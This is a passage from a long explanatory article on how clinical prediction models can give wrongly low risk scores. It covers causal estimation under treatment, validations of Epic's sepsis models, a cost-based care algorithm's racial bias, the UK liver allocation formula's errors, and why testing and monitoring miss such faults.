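| Normal | 600 | 300 | 30 | 2 |
| Low | 400 | 40 | 14 | 10 |

Of the 340 patients at home, 44 died, or 13%. This underestimates the risk for all 1,000 patients because doctors mostly sent home the healthier ones. Each patient sent home with normal oxygen represents two patients in the full group, and each one sent home with low oxygen represents ten. The weighted number of deaths is 30 × 2 + 14 × 10 = 200, which gives the correct risk of 20%.

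The calculation is easy, but van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions it depends on. The most demanding is exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same recorded data, those who got the treatment and those who did not must have had the same underlying risk. In the example, the developer could correct for oxygen level only because someone had recorded it. If doctors also kept patients in hospital because they looked exhausted, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate would still be too low. No test on the data can reveal this, so the developer would have to ask the doctors how they made their decisions.

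Positivity means that the data must include some untreated patients of every type. If doctors had admitted everyone with low oxygen, there would have been no deaths at home to multiply by ten. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that always gives aspirin to patients with certain heart conditions. Its records cannot show how these patients would have fared without aspirin. The 1997 pneumonia data did not meet this requirement for any type of patient, because all the patients had been in hospital.

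Consistency requires that untreated patients in the data had the same risk they would have had in the situation the model is meant to describe. If most patients sent home in the past had a nurse visiting daily, their death rate would be a poor estimate of the risk of going home alone.

The developer needs more data when treatment can start at any time. Doctors often start a drug because a patient's condition has changed, so the data must include repeated measurements of that condition and the start and end dates of each treatment.

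A randomized trial avoids the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to treat, because it assigns treatment at random. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, and some would be unethical, like the one the pneumonia researchers ruled out. A compromise is to build the model on ordinary patient records and take the treatment's effect from trials.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of this on the records of 4 million people in the UK and found a new way for a model to understate risk. Suppose a person with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking medication, and it has fallen to 130 by the next visit. A model that subtracts the drug's full effect and also uses the lower pressure will count the benefit twice. One fix is to keep using 140, the last reading before treatment.

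Fixing a drug's effect at the value from trials can also make predictions less accurate, because the effect is no longer fitted to the data. In one version that allowed for many treatments, predicted risks differed from observed ones by an average of about 0.5 percentage points. Sperrin and colleagues reduced this to 0.1 by using an ordinary prediction at a person's first visit and applying causal estimates only to later changes. The loss of accuracy may therefore be small, at least for heart disease prevention, where there are plenty of trials. Developers still need to know how each treatment affects the outcome, and the researchers say their conditions for a valid causal estimate need further checking.

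### Why transparency does not supply the missing number

A person who can read a model can see how it calculates the risk under usual care. To work out the risk without treatment, they also need to know how many deaths the treatment prevented, which the model doesn't include. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their readable models are still based on correlation and that adding causal analysis would be very useful but difficult.

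Readers can also misinterpret a transparent model. During the pandemic, researchers published a model of COVID-related deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it probably attributed some of the harm from smoking to those diseases. The researchers warned against interpreting the result causally. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers initially did so anyway, and France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

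Post hoc explanations of opaque models can be misread in the same way. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) make this point in an earlier version of their article, and add that larger datasets and more flexible methods won't remove the problem. With data from a million more inpatients, the invented hospital's model would estimate the 5% more precisely but get no closer to the 20%.

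## Which models in use have failed high-risk patients?

The pneumonia network never reached patients, but hospitals and health services have used other models that gave low scores to many high-risk patients. The best-documented cases are two sepsis models from Epic Systems (the largest US supplier of hospital record software), an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, and the formula that ranks people waiting for a liver transplant in the UK. The evidence mostly concerns how well these models predicted, and does not include a count of patients who died because of a wrong score.

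### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although outside researchers could not see its formula.

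*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. The results below are for an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
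| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct. A doctor who saw no alert learned very little, because the chance of sepsis was 5.4% in an unflagged hospitalization and 6.6% overall. Readers can easily mistake the model's AUC of 0.63 for the share of cases it flagged, which was 33%. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, for instance, reports that the adult model "correctly flags sepsis risk only 63% of the time".

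In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan team, explained why the two sets of figures differed. Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

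Testing the model against Epic's definition of sepsis is generous to Epic, because it measures how well the model agrees with doctors who already suspect sepsis. Hospitals buy an early warning to learn of sepsis before their doctors recognize it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study, which found that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

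Epic replied to the 2021 study, in part, that each health system has to choose its own threshold, and that a threshold that keeps false alarms down will miss some patients who become septic (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A lower threshold would have caught more of the 1,709 missed cases, but it could not have fixed the model's poor ranking of patients.

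Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss, and that in live use it would probably have found 183 of them. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment would have benefited them. But they made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and to find them staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged hospitalizations, or about 38 for each patient.

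Epic's wording implies that Michigan's clinicians were not acting on these alerts during the study. If so, the results show how poorly the model performed, but not that relying on it harmed anyone. A missed case would cause harm only if staff paid less attention to a patient because no alert had sounded, and the study did not examine whether they would.

### Results from other hospitals

The Epic sepsis model might have been an unusually bad fit for Michigan. In 2023, researchers from Michigan and two other universities published results from nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

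*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for each hospital. The model's AUC was 0.72 at the two hospitals where it performed best, where 4% to 5% of patients had sepsis. At the two where it performed worst, 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Those two hospitals were also large, and the published rates imply that they had almost 60% of all the sepsis cases in the study.

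Another study, at five hospitals in one health system, compared Epic's sepsis model with simple bedside scores that doctors already used. TechTarget reported that the model was more accurate than these scores at high thresholds, but gave later alerts and missed more cases. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had set the threshold several points higher than most customers do, and that a lower one would have produced earlier alerts.

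Patel and colleagues searched for every independent test of Epic's prediction tools published between 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, and three tested the sepsis model: the nine-hospital study and two from Michigan. The pooled AUC across the 11 sites was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below the range Epic had reported. Results varied so much between sites that the average is of limited use to any one hospital.

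The same review shows that a model can match its developer's figures and still miss many patients. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts which patients on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Its pooled AUC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. In a study at seven hospitals, the index caught only half of the patients who deteriorated when the threshold was 41, and 6% of its flags were correct. At a threshold of 54, 14% of the flags were correct, but the index caught only 24% of these patients.

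Epic replied, in a statement reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the meta-analysis consisted largely of studies of its first-generation models. This is true for sepsis, where all three studies tested the first version. But more than 100 health care organizations still used that version in August 2025, while 95 used the second, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues published in 2026.

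### Epic's current sepsis model

Epic trained the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing records. In 2026, Wong and colleagues reported its performance in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, where the old version was still running in the background. The new version did better at every site and threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients.

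To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
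| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row follows from the others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour before having a blood count. An early warning could hardly have helped these patients, who were septic almost on arrival. But a hospital that chose a threshold for "60% sensitivity" would get a warning for only about half of its sepsis patients, counting those left out.

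The threshold needed to catch 60% of patients also varied widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% even of the patients in the test. It could have discovered this only by checking the model on its own patients.

Michigan and Oregon, where the model did worst, contributed only tertiary centres, which take complicated cases from other hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. As in the nine-hospital study, results were weakest where patients were sickest, though the pattern was milder.

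The AUCs in the table treat each hospital stay as one prediction. In practice the model keeps updating its score, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 scores, any of which could cross the threshold. When the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis began within 12 hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

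The results also depend on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that the new version performed moderately well overall but raised many false alarms. Its accuracy and how much warning it gave varied considerably between definitions.

The four-system study could make the model look better than it is, because clinicians could see the new version's alerts and the study counted patients as septic only if someone had ordered cultures and given them antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

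Because the study counted only treated patients as having sepsis, it would have counted a patient as free of sepsis if both the model and the doctors had missed the condition. Stable sepsis rates do not rule this out. A missed alert matters most for these patients, but the 40% that the model failed to flag excludes them. The study also did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths.

### Epic's pediatric sepsis model

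Epic also supplies a sepsis model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed. In 2026, *JAMA Pediatrics* published a test of it on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. The researchers said the model had not been well tested before. This is partly a case of neglect, because hospitals were using the model without good evidence of which children it would miss.

According to TechTarget, 189 of the visits involved sepsis within 24 hours of arrival. The model identified 36% of them, catching about 68 children and missing about 121. Only 3% of its alerts were correct, so it must have raised roughly 2,300 alerts to catch those 68.

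Only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so clinicians could be nearly certain that a child was not septic before consulting the model. The article also cites the model's negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who are free of the disease) of 99% as grounds for near certainty that a child without an alert is not septic. A program that never raised an alert would have a value of 99.9%. On these figures, the absence of an alert lowered a child's chance of sepsis from about 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000.

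The model caught 22% of cases among Black children, 14 percentage points below its rate for all children. It also did worse for children under five and for those at smaller community hospitals. The difference by race is worrying, but the estimate may be imprecise. TechTarget does not report how many of the 189 children were Black. If 50 were, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 35%. The four-system study of the adult model found no major differences by race beyond those explained by underlying rates of sepsis.

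Epic objected that the researchers had judged the model by the Phoenix criteria, which identify sepsis differently from the model. If the model detects a broader or earlier form of illness, some of the false alarms may have been for children who were ill but did not meet the Phoenix criteria. The objection is a weaker defence of the missed cases, because children who meet those criteria have an infection with life-threatening organ dysfunction, and a hospital would want an alert for them under any definition of sepsis.

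The company also said that children with sepsis at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta received intravenous fluids significantly faster after the hospital introduced the model. The study it cited is probably *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which covers two emergency departments. The model's alert interrupted the nurse and led clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", so the huddle may have contributed as much to the improvement as the model's accuracy did. A model can speed up treatment for the cases it finds even if it misses most cases.

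The New York researchers were more concerned about the children the alerts miss. They warned that hospitals might rely on the alerts to meet sepsis screening requirements, and that staff might then be slower to examine a child who had not triggered one. They did not report this happening to any of the 121 children.

### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

A wrongly low score has a more direct effect when it controls access to a service. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that used predicted costs to choose patients for care-management programmes. The algorithm was proprietary, but the researchers obtained its scores and the medical records for patients at a large academic hospital, so they could check how ill people with the same score were.

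Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

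The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores.

The researchers worked with the company to change the target to a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. To do this, they only needed to know what the old algorithm was predicting, not how it worked internally. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call the study a classic demonstration of how the wrong target can produce severe bias.

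The study gives good evidence that the algorithm kept sick Black patients out of a programme meant for the sickest. It does not show how this affected their health, which would depend on how much the programme helped its participants.

### The UK's liver allocation formula

In 2018 the UK began offering most donated livers through a national scheme. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Under the new scheme, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient whenever a liver becomes available, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is the patient's expected survival with the liver minus expected survival without it.

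This formula was opaque to many of the people it affected, although it was not secret. Narayanan and colleagues describe it as a set of regression models that use 28 facts about the donor and the recipient. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team built a web app that calculates the score. A 2023 *Financial Times* investigation reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and the National Health Service repeatedly told her that she would not understand. Patients had no way to appeal the score, and their doctors could not override it.

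Harrison also co-wrote a paper reporting a serious error in it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) showed that the formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Suppose it predicts that a patient will live 4.5 years with a transplant and 2.5 without, for a score of 2.0. If recording a cancer raises the second figure to 3.5 years, the score falls to 1.0 and the patient drops down the list.

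During the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the formula rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. The health service revised the formula in 2022 to correct this.

The likely cause is selection bias. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer because the data on the two groups came from different sources. As a result, neither model had a weight for cancer that a reader could have recognised as wrong, and someone had to run the same patients through both models and compare the results to find the error.

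The formula already estimates survival under each option, as van Geloven and colleagues recommend for treatment decisions, but it still failed cancer patients because it compared two unlike groups.

Transplant doctors defended the scheme. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and fare badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first argument could explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer while they wait, but not why, of two patients with the same test results, the one with cancer should be expected to live longer.

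The harm is harder to assess because the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced. Narayanan and colleagues accept this, although they suspect that part of the gain came from sharing livers nationally. A liver that did not go to a cancer patient went to someone else, who may also have been close to death. Cancer patients lost offers they would have received under a correct formula, which is stronger evidence of harm than a low AUC, but the net effect on deaths is unknown.

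The 2022 revision did not fix another problem, which is that the formula counts only the next five years of survival. About 85% of transplant patients live at least that long, so most groups can expect about 4.5 of those years with a new liver, whatever their age. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which gives them lower scores. For example, a 30-year-old expected to live 3.5 of those five years without a transplant scores 1.0, while a 60-year-old expected to live 2.5 scores 2.0. The older patient gets the liver, even if it would have given the younger one 30 more years and the older one only 12.

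A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients. The developers had counted only five years of survival because data on longer survival were not readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to this limit through official channels and explained how it would disadvantage the young. The developers discussed the five-year limit in a 2024 paper but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

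## How do such errors go undetected?

Developers usually test a clinical prediction model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of past patients they left out of the training data. This catches many faults, but it can miss the asthma error completely, and the usual summary figures can hide others. Once in use, the model also changes how doctors treat patients, which makes later results harder to interpret.

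### Test patients who received the same care

The pneumonia researchers took their training and test patients from the same database. If hospitals treated asthma patients intensively in both groups, these patients died less often, and a model that rated them as low-risk was accurate on both the training and test data.

Correcting the error can even make the test results worse. Suppose a developer tests two models on the 1,000 inpatients of the invented hospital described earlier, 100 with asthma and 900 without. One model correctly predicts the risk under usual care, and the other the risk at home.

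| | Model of risk under usual care | Model of risk if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for asthma patients | 5% | 20% |
| Prediction for other patients | 11% | 13% |
| AUC in the test | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Deaths predicted (104 occurred) | 104 | 137 |

The second model is safer for deciding who can go home, but in the test it ranks patients worse than guessing would and predicts 32% too many deaths. A developer who relied on the test results would choose the first model. Both AUCs are close to 0.5 because the models have only one input. With 46 inputs, correcting the asthma error would probably still lower the AUC, but by much less.

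Checking asthma patients separately would not reveal the error, because the first model predicts that 5% of them will die and 5% do. External validation would not reveal it either if the other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively. The error would show up only where asthma patients got less care and died more often than predicted. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues conclude that a model's good performance on past data, including in external validation, does not guarantee that patients will benefit when doctors use it to choose treatment.

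### Averages that hide a small group

Other errors would show up in an ordinary test if someone checked the results for the affected patients separately. For example, a test might include 1,000 patients with a disease, 950 with a common form and 50 with a rare one. If the model flags 93% of the common cases and 33% of the rare ones, it flags 900 in total. Its overall sensitivity is then 90%, even though it misses two thirds of the rare cases. If it missed all of them, overall sensitivity would still be 88%.

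A developer who suspected a problem with the rare form might not be able to confirm it. A test with 200 cases would include only about ten rare ones. If the model flagged three of the ten, its true sensitivity for the rare form could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a model that looks for 14 conditions on chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

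The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87, which matched the published result for this type of model. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain, which treats the condition, and only 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the cases had a drain, which the model had apparently learned to use as a sign of pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. This was a research model, and the study did not examine its use on patients.

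The same team found a smaller gap in a model that detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model missed about 2% of all fractures but 10% of the 38 subtle ones, which doctors are presumably also most likely to miss.

A specialist can look for such groups in advance by listing the important subtypes of a disease and labelling the test cases accordingly, but this works only for subtypes on the list. A reviewer can also study the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but has to recognise a pattern in them, and a rare subtype may produce only a handful. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had a program sort the X-rays into clusters using the model's internal calculations, then compared the clusters' error rates. Drains were present in 84% of pneumothorax cases in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one, so a person comparing the two might well have spotted the difference.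 On a set of bone X-rays, the method did not separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

Developers of medical models often split their test patients by details in the record, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot reveal a weakness linked to something nobody recorded. According to the paper, clusters based on a network's calculations may also miss some details, because training encourages the network to ignore those that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis.

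### Scores that follow the doctor

The chest X-ray model did best on patients whose illness doctors had already found. A sepsis model can do the same if its inputs include the tests and drugs that doctors order. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the patient's score crosses the alert threshold at 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation of the model would count this as a correct warning two hours in advance, although the doctor had acted an hour before the alert.

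In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, the Michigan study mentioned in the previous section, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from such cases. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician might already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

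The researchers took each patient's highest score and repeated the analysis with earlier cut-off points.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that included all the scores would have got a higher AUC than Epic reported. With only the scores from before the first order, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as patients overall (4.9% of all stays involved sepsis).

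Some of the drop occurs because less information about a patient is available early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that it relied on orders, including those for antibiotics, which were one of its inputs.

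The method may also somewhat understate both models' performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and so may have had much longer to receive one high score. But this would not change the finding that the Epic model flagged only one in five sepsis patients before a clinician had ordered anything.

Testing a model only on scores from before the formal onset of sepsis does not solve the problem, because the formal onset can come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which many models use in training. A model that gave four hours' warning by that definition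 would alert three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. The gap may be smaller on a busy ward, where sepsis is harder to spot than in a written case.

The measured accuracy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model still depends on which scores evaluators count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately.

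### What a hospital notices after deployment

A hospital could in principle find the remaining errors by monitoring the model in use, but the most dangerous ones are easy to overlook. In the example from the first section, the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and misses 30 of the 100 who die. Staff have to deal with 130 false alarms and will probably complain about them. The 30 missed patients trigger no alerts, so nobody has a reason to look at their scores, and their deaths look like any others.

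To find these patients, someone would have to look up the earlier scores of everyone who died. Even this search could miss a patient whom doctors sent home because of a low score and who then died at home or in another hospital. If staff respond to the complaints by raising the alert threshold, the model will miss more patients.

Correct alerts can make a good model look inaccurate. If a model flags 100 patients with a 30% risk of death, and prompt treatment lowers that risk to 10%, the alerts save 20 lives. But the model's positive predictive value falls from 30% to 10%, because only ten of the flagged patients now die. A hospital that looks only at this figure might stop using a model that works. If the developer instead retrains the model on the new data, the next version will repeat the pneumonia models' error by giving such patients a risk of 10%, and doctors who trust it may stop giving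 them the treatment that lowered their risk.

In a 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a benefit of this kind could change how we interpret results like the poor AUC in the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model. Such a benefit is unlikely to explain the Michigan result because, according to Kamran and colleagues, the test left out hospital stays in which the model could have sent alerts.

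### Predictions that bring about their own truth

Sometimes using a model harms patients while its test results improve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with an invented cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

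With made-up figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results could look like this:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After (only slow-growing treated) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months. The AUC rises because the patients the model ranked lowest now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

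Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which goes as follows:

1. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. The model then divides patients into two groups by a yes-or-no feature that doctors had ignored, and the mix of patients stays the same.
2. The hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted outcome. Treatment therefore changes for one group, and the other group's outcomes stay as they were.
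3. Assume that the treatment does not make either group worse off. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the worse outlook loses the treatment and does worse or the same. If they used to treat no one, the group with the better outlook gains it and does better or the same.
4. Either way, the gap between the groups cannot shrink, so the AUC stays the same or rises. The researchers call such a model "self-fulfilling".
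5. If doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that lost it, the model is also harmful.

The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC in earlier tests gives no protection. Nor does a rising AUC always mean harm. Under the same assumptions about the patients and the old treatment policy, its meaning depends on whom doctors used to treat and whom they treat now:

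| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The asthma error belongs in the third row, because hospitals admitted everyone in the data but would now admit only patients with high scores. If the invented hospital sent its asthma patients home, the extra deaths would lower the model's AUC from 0.53 to 0.46. Monitoring could reveal this error, but only after patients had died, and only if the hospital learned of deaths at home. With a more complex model and relatively few asthma patients, the drop in AUC could be too small to notice.

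Calibration would change in the cancer centre too. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but after deployment only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was well calibrated before deployment can remain well calibrated only if treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment may therefore be a sign that the model has helped or harmed patients. But a developer may see it as a fault and update the model to predict 20%. The updated model would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and the centre would continue to withhold radiotherapy from patients who would benefit from it.

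These are mathematical results, and the researchers have not measured how often hospitals cause such harm. The results also rest on simple assumptions, whereas real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, and real models use many inputs. In simulations with values the researchers considered reasonable, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Doctors do follow the kind of policy they describe in small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are used to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

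Withholding treatment also stops doctors from discovering that a prediction is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital stops offering ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure because a model predicts that their probability of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no new cases from which to learn this.

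### How many hospitals test their models?

These errors can go undetected because many hospitals do not test all the models they use. Using a 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Health Affairs* that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61% of those hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* explains that these figures count hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models on their own patients.

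In the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Counting hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 76% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

The survey relies on hospitals' own reports and does not show how good the tests were. A hospital that tested Epic's first sepsis model using every score up to discharge might have found an AUC near 0.87, and could truthfully say it had evaluated the model for accuracy. Tests for bias are more likely to reveal a weak subgroup, but only if the hospital has recorded which patients belong to it.

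Many hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their record software. In the 2025 survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from that company (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals with Epic's software were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals with other software. A hospital can therefore acquire a model without staff who know how to test it.

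Without a proprietary model's formula, independent researchers need access to a hospital that already runs the model and has stored its scores, as the Michigan researchers had. They also cannot easily alter one detail of a patient's record to see how the score changes. Researchers found the error in the UK's liver formula with this kind of test.

Epic's second sepsis model is even harder to test on behalf of other hospitals, because each hospital's version is trained on local data. A good result at one hospital is therefore only indirect evidence about the version used at another. In 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* still described evaluations of the model as limited.

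## Can an inspectable model be as accurate, and does inspection catch errors?

A doctor who reads the model's calculation can find the asthma error, which an ordinary test on past inpatients cannot reveal. Inspection protects patients only if developers can build readable models that predict about as well as opaque ones, and if readers notice the errors. Readable models have done well on tables of routine clinical data. There is much less evidence that readers notice errors, and in some experiments people were worse at it when they could see how the model worked.

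### How a GA2M works

For their 2015 refit of the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has one graph for each variable and a few more for pairs of variables. Anyone can work out a patient's risk by reading a score off each graph and adding up the scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

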